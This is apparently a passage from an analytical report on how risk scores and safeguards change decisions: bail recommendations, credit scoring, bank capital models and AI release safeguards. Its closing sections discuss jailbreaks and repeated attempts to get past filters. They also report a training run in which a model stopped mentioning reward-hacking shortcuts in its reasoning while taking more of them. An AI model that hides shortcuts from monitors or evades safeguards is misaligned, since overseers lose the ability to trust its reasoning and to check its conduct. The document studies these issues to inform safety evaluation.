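The best evidence against the information explanation comes from the easiest cases. About 7% of defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, with no past convictions, missed hearings or pending cases. A judge hardly needs a risk level to see that these defendants are low risk, and judges were already releasing 66% of them without money bail. The recommendation still raised that share by 14 to 15 percentage points.

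These results are good evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide, but weaker evidence that the rest of the effect comes from judges wanting protection from blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought they should respect it. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. A better test would compare judges who expect a close election with judges who expect no opponent, because those facing a close election have more need of protection from blame.

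Anecdotes make it plausible that a recommendation gives judges cover for releasing people. Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also give cover for harsh decisions. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people, and critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Officials who remember that case have a reason to follow a harsh recommendation even when it looks wrong.

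### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky's recommendations were lenient, while those in Dane County, Wisconsin, were often stricter than the judge's decisions. The county is therefore a useful place to check whether a tool can make judges stricter as well as more lenient.

In the trial, a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. Judges received a printout with the scores, the defendant's record and a recommendation in even-numbered cases, and decided without it in odd-numbered ones. The recommendation was either cash bail, which defendants must deposit before they can leave, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

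*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of an experiment. The judge saw a printout of the risk score in about half of them. The judge chose a signature bond 705 times with the printout and 705 times without it. Missed hearings and new crimes were also about equally common in the two groups. There were 60 cases of new violent crime in the group with the printout and 49 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

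*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the same cases by what the tool recommended, including those in which the judge never saw the recommendation. The percentages in this table, calculated from the paper's counts, give reason to doubt that the judge ignored the tool.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
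|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |
| Signature bond | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |
| All cases | 25% of 943 cases | 26% of 948 cases |

The printout made the judge harsher when it recommended cash bail and more lenient when it recommended a signature bond. These changes cancelled out, so a reviewer who looked only at the total number of releases would have missed both. The change in the second row, taken alone, could be chance. But across all cases, the judge disagreed with the tool 30% of the time without the printout and 24.5% with it, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

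Ben-Michael and colleagues found that more agreement with the tool did not bring better decisions. Nobody knows what a defendant subject to cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but because chance alone determined which cases came with the printout, they could compare the judge's error rates with and without it. Automatically following the tool would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mostly by requiring cash from people who would have caused no trouble.

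The trial may understate the effect of the tool. A judge who reads hundreds of printouts may learn which facts the score counts, and then use that knowledge in the odd-numbered cases too. That would make the two groups of cases look more alike than cases from courts with and without the tool. The trial also covers only one county, and Imai and colleagues had only the first year of results from the 30-month trial when they wrote.

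### Judges who follow the score and judges who do not

Virginia uses a risk score later in the process, when judges sentence people convicted of felonies. Jennifer Doleac, who also worked on the disputed naloxone study, studied the score's use with Stevenson. In a talk on an early version of the work, Doleac (2019) reported that scoring just above the "low-risk" cutoff raised the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. Offenders just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, so the label itself must have influenced judges.

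Across the state, however, the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they were pursuing aims the score does not measure. That can be proper at sentencing. Bail is supposed to secure attendance at court and protect the public, but a sentence also punishes, and an offender who is unlikely to commit another crime may still deserve prison.

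Averages like these combine judges who rely on the tool with judges who give it little weight. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared the two groups. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed it at a high rate released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, but defendants who came before the high-rate judges were no more likely to reoffend.

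Anwar and colleagues measured reoffending among everyone assigned to each group of judges, including the defendants the judges jailed. The choice of group matters because if the same share of *released* defendants had reoffended, three times as many releases would have meant three times as many reoffenders. Suppose one judge releases 20 of 100 defendants and another releases 60 of 100. If ten of each judge's 100 defendants reoffend, the extra 40 releases have not raised the total.

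This is the most encouraging result in the bail research, but it contrasts with the result from Dane County, where the tool's advice was worse than the judge's own decisions. The difference may come from the quality of the tools and their cutoffs. Judges who trust the tool may also differ in other ways, such as the conditions they attach to release. Anwar and colleagues could not explain half of the variation in how often judges followed the advice, so it is uncertain whether a reluctant judge made to comply would get the same results as a willing one.

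### Unequal treatment with the same score

Courts adopt risk scores partly to make judges treat similar defendants alike, but in Kentucky the recommendation led judges to treat Black and white defendants less alike. Before June 2011, judges released Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk without money bail at similar rates. Albright found that afterwards the rate was about 10 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. The recommendation had raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants.

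Most of the racial difference was between judges rather than within each judge's decisions. When Albright estimated each judge's response to the law separately, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges' responses were about 4 points weaker for every additional 10 points in the Black share of their defendants.

Albright suggests that judges may feel less protected by a recommendation in places with more racial diversity, where leniency might attract more criticism. This fits the idea that recommendations give judges cover, but the data do not establish it. The link between judges' responses and their defendants' race was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so some other difference between rural and non-rural counties may explain it.

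The source of the inequality affects the remedy. Black defendants in Kentucky had higher scores on average because they had more missed hearings and past convictions on record. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the score accounts for about a third of it, and the uneven way judges overrode the recommendations accounts for the rest. Anwar and colleagues likewise found smaller racial gaps in detention among judges who followed the advice more often.

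In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences, but the printout seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. Only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, so the gender finding needs confirmation.

If a tool makes approval easier for one group but not for another, the average offset may look satisfactory even though people with the same estimated risk are treated differently.

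### Releasing people without asking a judge

Kentucky later took some decisions away from judges. Between 2013 and 2017, its counties adopted a programme that automatically released people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours if their combined PSA score, on a scale from 2 to 12, was below 8. About 21% of cases qualified. These defendants paid nothing to leave jail and did not owe a set sum if they missed court. All other cases went to a judge as before.

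*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared qualifying and non-qualifying cases in 99 counties before and after each county joined the programme. Before the programme, judges had released only 20% of qualifying defendants on these terms, even though they were low-risk and accused of minor offences. The programme raised that share by about 50 percentage points.

The figures for money bail allow a rough comparison between the automatic programme and the 2011 recommendation. Before the 2011 law, judges imposed money bail or outright detention in 69 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk cases. The law reduced that by about 15 cases, a cut of 22%. The automatic programme reduced money bail by nearly 21 percentage points, from 33% of qualifying cases, a cut of 63%. Defendants in the automatic programme faced less serious charges, so judges might have been more willing to release them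 anyway, but the difference is still large.

Hours in detention fell by 43%, which spared defendants a total of about 25 years in jail for each year of the programme. Some of the reduction came from people no longer having to wait for a judge. Missed hearings rose by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. Rearrests rose by an estimated 0.7 points, from 8.4%, which could be chance, although the data are also compatible with a rise of up to 1.7 points.

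The extra misconduct came mainly from people who would otherwise have had to pay money bail. In this group, ending money bail caused about 12% of those who would have attended court to miss a hearing, and led to one more rearrest for every ten people it spared a longer jail stay. Replacing unsecured bail, which defendants owe only if they break the terms of release, made almost no difference to misconduct.

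Removing judges from the decision also lost their ability to pick out a safer group to release. Albright estimated that people released because of the programme were about twice as likely to miss court as the people judges were already releasing on the same terms. But the judges had released far fewer people than the risks seemed to justify.

Albright looked for signs that judges had made up for the automatic releases by becoming stricter in the cases they still controlled, and found none. But the study covers only the first three quarters after each county joined, which is too short a period to rule out the kind of drift that Stevenson observed over several years.

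### What bail adds to a forecast

The simple forecast described earlier counted the refused proposals that would pass once a tool had lowered their estimated harm. Applied to Kentucky in 2011, it would have greatly overestimated the change. All the low- and moderate-risk defendants fell within the new limit, so it would have predicted release without money bail for the 69 in every hundred who had previously been denied it. About 15 of those 69 received it. If more than half of that gain then disappeared, as it did in Stevenson's figures, the lasting increase was around a tenth of the forecast.

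The method assumes that approvers refuse because the estimated harm is too high and will accept once the estimate is low enough. Kentucky's judges had other reasons to refuse, including the blame they would face if a release went wrong, and they could override the recommendation in a few words. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that decision aids, which leave the final say to judges, have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

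A reviewer should ask who will be blamed for a bad result if the approver follows the tool, and who will be blamed if the approver overrides it. When following a lenient recommendation shifts blame to a legislature, approvals can rise even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk. The increase can be several times larger if a rule makes the decision, because no individual approver can then be blamed.

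These findings do not carry over directly to air strikes, because a commander may never learn that a strike killed civilians, while a Kentucky judge may have to explain a rearrest to voters. Approvers who seldom face blame have less need for a recommendation to protect them from it, so a recommendation may change their decisions mainly by changing what they believe about the harm.

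## Watching what lenders do once a score decides

A lender usually learns within a year or two whether a borrower has stopped paying, and usually loses money if so. Lenders therefore have records and a motive for checking their estimates of harm, which commanders often lack. But a lender that sells the loan, or leaves depositors and taxpayers with part of the risk, may gain from an estimate that is too low.

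### From score to decision

The FICO score, developed by Fair Isaac, is the most widely used credit score in the United States. It ranks people by how likely they are to have trouble with credit in the next two years, which can mean anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. As Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) explain in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, the calculation uses a person's borrowing history, such as outstanding debt, but not income or assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

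As with bail, someone has to choose a cutoff, and a lender's choice depends on how much it earns from a repaid loan and how much it loses on a default. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. The lender breaks even when one borrower in five defaults, so it sets the cutoff at the score where past borrowers defaulted at that rate. If somebody else bears half of the loss, a default costs the lender only $2,000, and it breaks even when one borrower in three defaults. The lender can then profitably accept people with lower scores, even though they are no more likely to repay than before.

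### A car lender that collected its own debts

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, they compare the year 2000 with the 12 months after the company adopted automated scoring at the end of June 2001.

Before the change, dealership staff asked applicants about their income, work and debts, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. Afterwards, the company calculated a score from each applicant's credit records. The riskiest applicants had to pay up to $1,500 up front, while the safest could borrow enough for a newer car. Interest rates hardly changed, because they were already close to the legal limit, at around 28% a year.

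| | Before scoring | After scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who bought a car | 43% | 37% |
| Buyers who defaulted | 67% | 62% |
| Average price of a car | $8,370 | $9,368 |
| Average operating profit per sale | $1,746 | $2,891 |

A smaller share of applicants bought a car, probably because the riskiest had to pay more up front, and a smaller share of buyers defaulted. Defaults therefore fell by a fifth, from about 29 per 100 applicants to 23. But the average buyer borrowed about 10% more, measured as the price less the down payment. If defaulters borrowed as much as other buyers, the amount lent to them per applicant fell by only about 13%.

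The score affected high-risk and low-risk applicants differently. Among every 100 high-risk applicants, about 12 fewer bought a car and 9 fewer defaulted. If the remaining buyers behaved as they would have before, roughly three quarters of the people the new terms kept out would have defaulted. Low-risk applicants bought cars as often as before, but paid $1,125 more for them on average.

The study covers only one company and has no control group, so something else might have contributed to these changes. But local unemployment rose from 3.6% to 5%, which should have made defaults more common, and profit per sale increased at every dealership. Both facts make it more likely that scoring was responsible.

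It is less clear whether the score replaced the judgement of local staff. The 2009 draft found little sign that profits at strong and weak dealerships had converged, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that the differences narrowed.

### Mortgages just above 620

The car company collected the payments on its loans, so it lost money when it misjudged a buyer. Many American mortgage lenders instead *securitised* their loans, selling them in bundles to investors, who then received the borrowers' payments. In the market for subprime mortgages, which mainly serves people with weaker credit, the share of lending that was securitised rose from less than 30% in 1995 to more than 80% in 2006.

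In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, issued guidelines urging caution about borrowers with credit scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same cutoff when they took over the subprime market, and that this weakened lenders' checks in four steps.

1. Investors saw the facts that lenders reported, such as the score, the interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They did not see what a careful loan officer might discover, such as whether the borrower's income was likely to last.
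2. Investors bought loans more readily if the score was at least 620. A lender was therefore more likely to be left holding a loan to someone who scored 619 than to someone who scored 621.
3. Checking a borrower's circumstances takes time, and the benefit goes to whoever holds the loan when it might default. Lenders therefore did less checking at 621.
4. More people with a score of 621 got loans, including some whom a proper check would have excluded, and more of them defaulted.

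To test this account, Keys and colleagues compared loans on either side of the 620 line, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants who scored 13 and 14. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. In the population, the number of people changes smoothly from one credit score to the next, so a sudden jump in loans or defaults at 620 probably comes from how lenders or investors treat people there. The researchers plotted the outcome at each score, fitted one smooth curve below 620 and another above it, and measured the gap between the curves at 620.

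The data covered more than a million securitised home loans from 2001 to 2006. The researchers concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. About twice as many of these loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 had a default rate within two years that was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average of about 5%, although their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. Interest rates did not jump at 620, so borrowers paid nothing extra for the added risk.

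An example with 100 loans just below the line and 210 just above it shows the effect on total harm. At a default rate of 5%, the first group produces 5 defaults, while the second, at 5.5% to 6%, produces about 12. Even at 5%, the second group would have produced 10 or 11, so most of the additional defaults come from the number of loans rather than the higher default rate. The data contain only loans that lenders sold, so the true difference in the number of loans may have been smaller.

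Two other results fit the explanation that lenders skipped checks. First, among borrowers who documented their income and assets, a similar cutoff at 600 also doubled the number of loans but made no significant difference to defaults. Skipping a check probably does less damage when the paperwork already shows most of what the check would find. Second, lenders had to take back loans that defaulted within three months, and the gap in default rates at 620 opened about four months after lending.

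### The dispute over resale

The comparison at 620 shows the effect of easier resale only if nothing else changed at that score. Bubb and Kaufman argue in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that lenders' screening rules also changed there. They say lenders took the cutoff directly from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose guidelines called for closer examination of applicants below 620, and that underwriting software then spread the rule.

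Such a rule can make sense even for a lender that keeps all its loans. Suppose a thorough check costs $400 and a default costs $40,000. The check is worthwhile if it prevents at least one default per 100 applicants, which becomes less likely as scores rise. At the score where the lender stops checking, the default rate jumps by about one percentage point, even though the lender is spending its money sensibly.

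Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at a credit score of 620, but the share of loans that lenders securitised did not. If easier resale had caused the weaker checks, that share should have jumped too.

Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation with evidence from Georgia and New Jersey. In 2002 both states passed laws against abusive lending that made mortgages harder to sell to investors, and both later softened those laws. The jumps at 620 shrank while the strict rules applied and returned afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults without affecting resale. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans securitised.

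The two sides also disagree about which loans to compare. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had hidden the jump in the private market by combining two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that lenders still applied the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and retained loans and again concluded that securitisation had affected checks on low-documentation subprime borrowers.

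The cutoff survived after private buyers had left, so it is unlikely that their demand was its only cause. Resale may still have weakened checks further. Both sides accept that lenders checked people above the cutoff less carefully and that loans just above it defaulted more often than loans just below it, which is the main warning for anyone who designs a cutoff.

The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If easy resale was the cause, requiring lenders to keep part of the risk should make them check more carefully. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adopted such a requirement, set at 5% of securitised mortgages. If lenders were following guidelines, whoever writes the guidelines can move the cutoff score or require a basic check of borrowers above it.

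### Why a good default model can stop working

A prediction can also fail because people start to rely on it. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders had more reason to make loans that looked good on the facts they reported to investors, even when unreported facts suggested a weaker borrower. An earlier draft of the paper found that a default model fitted to loans from a period of low securitisation predicted too few defaults on later loans. The errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most, such as those with little documentation.

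Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 620 and look identical in the lender's records. Half have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, and half have insecure jobs and a 12% chance. At first the lender calls their employers and lends only to the 50 people with secure jobs, and two of them default. An analyst who fits a model to these loans correctly finds that borrowers with a score of 620 default 4% of the time.

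Investors then use the model to decide what to buy, and the lender stops telephoning applicants because the calls no longer affect the price. It lends to all 100 applicants. The model predicts four defaults, but eight occur. The applicants and the formula haven't changed, but the default rate has doubled because the old rate depended on phone calls that nobody had recorded. The number of loans has also doubled, so there are four times as many defaults.

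This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Testing the model on more of the old loans would not reveal the problem, because the lender made all of them with the check in place. A machine-learning model that fitted those loans more closely would fail in the same way. Refitting the model to the new loans would correct the average forecast to 8%, but the lender would still have no reason to resume the calls. Borrowers with secure jobs might then pay higher interest to cover the others' defaults.

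Mortgage forecasts failed partly because lenders changed their behaviour, but falling house prices also increased defaults. A model fitted while prices were rising would have missed that increase however careful lenders had been. The errors were concentrated among poorly documented borrowers, which is better evidence of the change in behaviour than the overall failure is, although those borrowers may also have been less able to cope when prices fell.

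### German banks and their own risk models

Mortgage lenders used scores an outside company had calculated. German banks had more control, because from 2007 some could use their own forecasts to determine how much capital they needed. A bank's *capital* is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the standard rules, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a typical company without security. Under international standards called Basel II, a bank with approved models needed less for borrowers it considered safe and more for those it considered risky.

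*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses records from Germany's central bank. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but they held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, after checking that the bank had already used each model for at least three years. So for several years, these banks had some loans whose capital requirement depended on the forecast and others whose requirement did not.

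| Company loans, 2008 to 2012 | Forecast affected capital | Forecast did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actually defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |

The recession does not explain the difference, because banks underestimated defaults on the first group every year, including during the recovery, and generally overestimated them on the second. The two groups might have contained different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also compared forecasts for the same company in the same year. Forecasts were 22% to 29% lower when a bank's capital depended on them.

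Banks with less capital to spare made lower forecasts for the same company, as one would expect if they were trying to reduce their capital requirement. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, about 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew the true risk. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the forecasts because the researchers had to infer them and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

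Banks don't seem to have lowered their forecasts for existing loans when the rules changed. Supervisors might have noticed if they had. The worst errors were in new loans. By 2010, forecasts were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of a company out of the model, although Behn and colleagues did not observe them doing so and do not accuse the banks of fraud.

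Part of the error could also have been unintentional. Suppose three banks estimate a company's default risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true risk is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan and will probably win the business. If this happens repeatedly, each bank can be right on average about all the companies it assesses and still underestimate the risk of those it lends to. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The same thing can happen within one organisation if staff compare several plans and choose the one with the lowest estimated harm.

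### How a low estimate frees capital

The relative errors were largest for the quarter of loans with the lowest forecasts. Banks predicted that 0.06% of these borrowers would default within a year, but 0.53% did. According to Behn and colleagues, the low forecasts reduced the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending from €6.10 to €1.90. The next table applies those figures to an imaginary bank with €6.1 million of capital that lends as much as the rules allow.

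| | Accurate forecast | Low forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 0.53% | 0.06% |
| Capital required per €100 lent | €6.10 | €1.90 |
| Maximum lending | €100 million | €321 million |
| Loans the bank expects to default | €0.53 million | €0.19 million |
| Loans that do default | €0.53 million | €1.70 million |

The real value of the bank's defaulting loans has more than tripled, although its own forecasts imply a fall of almost two thirds. The larger bank is also more fragile. If a severe recession cost each version of the bank 2% of its lending, the smaller one would lose €2 million and survive, while the larger one would lose €6.4 million, which is more than all its capital.

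Real banks expanded their lending much less. After the reform, lending by banks that adopted the models grew by about 9% relative to lending by other banks. They still had to find companies that wanted to borrow, and the low forecasts did not affect every loan as strongly. Not all of the growth was a sign of failure, because the reform was meant to encourage lending to safer companies. Some of it probably replaced loans from smaller banks, whose lending stayed flat or declined.

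Most of the added danger came from banks holding less capital against each loan. Behn and colleagues estimate that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76% more than the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. A reviewer who watched only for a surge in lending would have seen the 9% increase and missed the larger capital shortfall.

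In 2017 the Basel Committee, the international body that sets these standards, agreed to limit how far banks can use their models to reduce the capital they must hold. The changes include a minimum for each default forecast and for the total capital requirement. The minimum forecast would have to be about 0.5% to correct the average error in the safest quarter of German loans, but a minimum that high would overstate the risk of companies that really were safer.

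The floor on total capital limits the damage without correcting the forecasts. As a simplified example, if the floor were 70% of the standard €8, the bank in the table would need at least €5.60 per €100 and could lend no more than €109 million. But a bank with accurate forecasts and very safe borrowers would also have to hold at least €5.60.

### Who gained and who bore the losses

The car company gained over $1,000 per sale. Its safer customers got newer cars, but prices rose about $700 more than the dealer's costs did, so the company kept much of the benefit. Most of the high-risk applicants who could no longer buy under the new terms would probably have defaulted and risked losing both the car and their down payment. About a quarter would probably have repaid, and they lost access to a car they could have afforded.

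People with credit scores just above 620 found it easier to buy a home than people just below, and most kept up their payments for at least two years. Loans made near the end of the boom did much worse. About 15% of low-documentation lending in 2006, by value, was in default 10 to 15 months later. Those borrowers could lose their homes. If a loan had lasted beyond its first three months, investors bore most of the loss that would otherwise have fallen on the lender.

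In Germany, the large banks gained market share from smaller ones, and companies with low predicted risk found it easier to borrow. Shareholders benefited too, since the banks that adopted the models paid out 40% of their profits between 2008 and 2012, while the others, as a group, added to their capital. Insurance largely protects depositors, so much of the risk from thinner capital fell on the insurance funds and on taxpayers who might have to rescue a failing bank. Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh that risk against the value of the extra credit. The comparison would be difficult because companies benefit from the credit every year, while the cost may not appear until a large bank fails.

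## Judging safeguards that allow an AI model to be released

A German bank that forecast fewer defaults could lend more with the same capital. Similarly, an AI developer that adds safeguards to a dangerous model can release it to more people. The bank sees when its borrowers default, but the developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack.

### From a dangerous ability to a release

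The large developers follow roughly the same steps. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If they find one, they add safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. Senior managers release the model once they judge that risk acceptable.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, or limit who gets access. They can also use a *classifier*, a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's (2026) policy page combines access limits, classifiers that work while the model is answering, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for fixing *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

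Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. For its Astra model, OpenAI uses monitors that read the model's written reasoning whenever the model acts as an agent, including during training, and alert a security team to risky activity.

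Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The earlier limit already applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly allows general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level" only after an internal body accepts a written case that safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

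The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. For each type of threat, staff estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision.

All these frameworks allow a better safeguard to change a decision from refusing a model's release to approving it. That is their purpose, and it is reasonable if the estimate of the remaining risk covers everyone who will use the model.

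Under Anthropic's standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, developers should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Reviewers who estimate the added risk one user at a time could miss a large total risk. A rise of one in a billion in each user's chance of causing a catastrophe seems negligible, but among 100 million users it adds up to a chance of about 10%.

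Another difficulty is how to count risks that already exist. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Staff may now argue partly from *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what other companies' models already pose. According to Fortune, OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

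The marginal argument is sound when an attacker denied one model would use another. But if five developers each justify a release by pointing to the other four, every release can look harmless even though the attacker can choose among five models. Anthropic's policy limits this somewhat. Staff must still report the absolute risk, and if the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

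### One model, two releases

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic initially judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026. It gave a preview version to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

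On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two have the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains, but Fable has more safeguards. The system passes certain requests from Fable users about hacking, biology or chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. When it catches a request, the user therefore gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give. The added risk comes from dangerous requests that the system misses and from kinds of harm it does not look for.

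This is the clearest public example of safeguards allowing a model to be released. On the same day, Anthropic released the underlying model to the public with the safeguards and to a selected group with some of them lifted. Anthropic evidently did not think the model was suitable for everyone without those safeguards.

Still, the safeguards may not fully explain the timing. Between the preview and the public release, defenders had time to fix weaknesses in their systems, and Anthropic produced a new version of the model. Rivals' progress may also have made waiting seem less useful. Nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered.

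### A filter that stops 95% of harmful requests

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. The amount of misuse also depends on how many people have the system.

Suppose a restricted model receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and answers all of them. The developer adds a filter that blocks 95% of them and opens the model to the public, and use grows thirtyfold. If the share of harmful requests stays the same, there are 30,000 a month. The filter blocks 28,500 and the model answers 1,500. Harmful answers have risen by 50%, although each harmful request is 20 times less likely to succeed.

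The break-even rule gives the growth in harmful requests that cancels the benefit of a filter.

| Harmful requests stopped | Growth that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

A public release can easily reach the bottom row. If a model goes from 10,000 people at partner organisations to 10 million members of the public, and use per person stays the same, total use grows a thousandfold.

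The share of harmful requests will probably also rise when the public gains access, since the developer chose the partners partly because it trusted them. If that share triples while use grows thirtyfold, users will make 90,000 harmful requests, and the filter will let through 4,500.

People can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one version of a request will often catch similar ones. But someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to reuse it and share it with others. A developer can close accounts after several suspicious requests, which helps if opening a new account is difficult. A test of the filter should therefore measure both how many requests get through and how many determined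 people eventually succeed.

Counting answers can also exaggerate the harm. The hundredth copy of the same instructions adds little to the first, and many harmful answers repeat what anyone can find online. It is more worrying when counting understates the harm. If the 28,500 blocked requests came mostly from beginners and the 1,500 answered ones from skilled attackers, the filter has prevented much less than 95% of the harm.

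### What to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still scored 48 points higher than the previous model. Without this safeguard, the increase would have been 57.5 points, so it prevented about a sixth of the increase.

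The right comparison depends on what Moonshot would have done without the safeguard. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguard lowered the released model's score by 9.5 points. If it would have withheld the unmodified model, the safeguard enabled a release that raised the score of Moonshot's best public model by 48 points. Moonshot had released earlier Kimi models freely, so it may well have released this one anyway.

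Test scores don't measure how many attacks occur. Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems, and attackers who already had access to an equally capable model from another company gained little. Still, a press release that mentioned only the fall from 90.5% to 81% would lead readers to think that hacking had become harder.

On 4 November Moonshot published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with the right hardware can now run a copy. Removing material from the training data affects every copy, whereas a filter on Moonshot's servers doesn't restrain people who run their own. In that respect Moonshot chose a suitable safeguard.

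But people can retrain the copies, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out. According to Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, it is relatively cheap and easy for someone with the weights to make a version that serves their own aims. They also point out that a developer can change or withdraw access to a model it keeps on its own servers if the model proves more dangerous than expected. Moonshot cannot do that for copies people have already downloaded.

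### Fewer signs of cheating without less cheating

Even a correct comparison is misleading if the safeguard changes the measurement more than the behaviour. In October 2026 Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

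A reviewer who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. By the break-even rule, if the 61% cut were genuine, use could grow to about two and a half times its original level before total harm rose. But if the model was still taking as many shortcuts as before, any growth in use would raise total harm.

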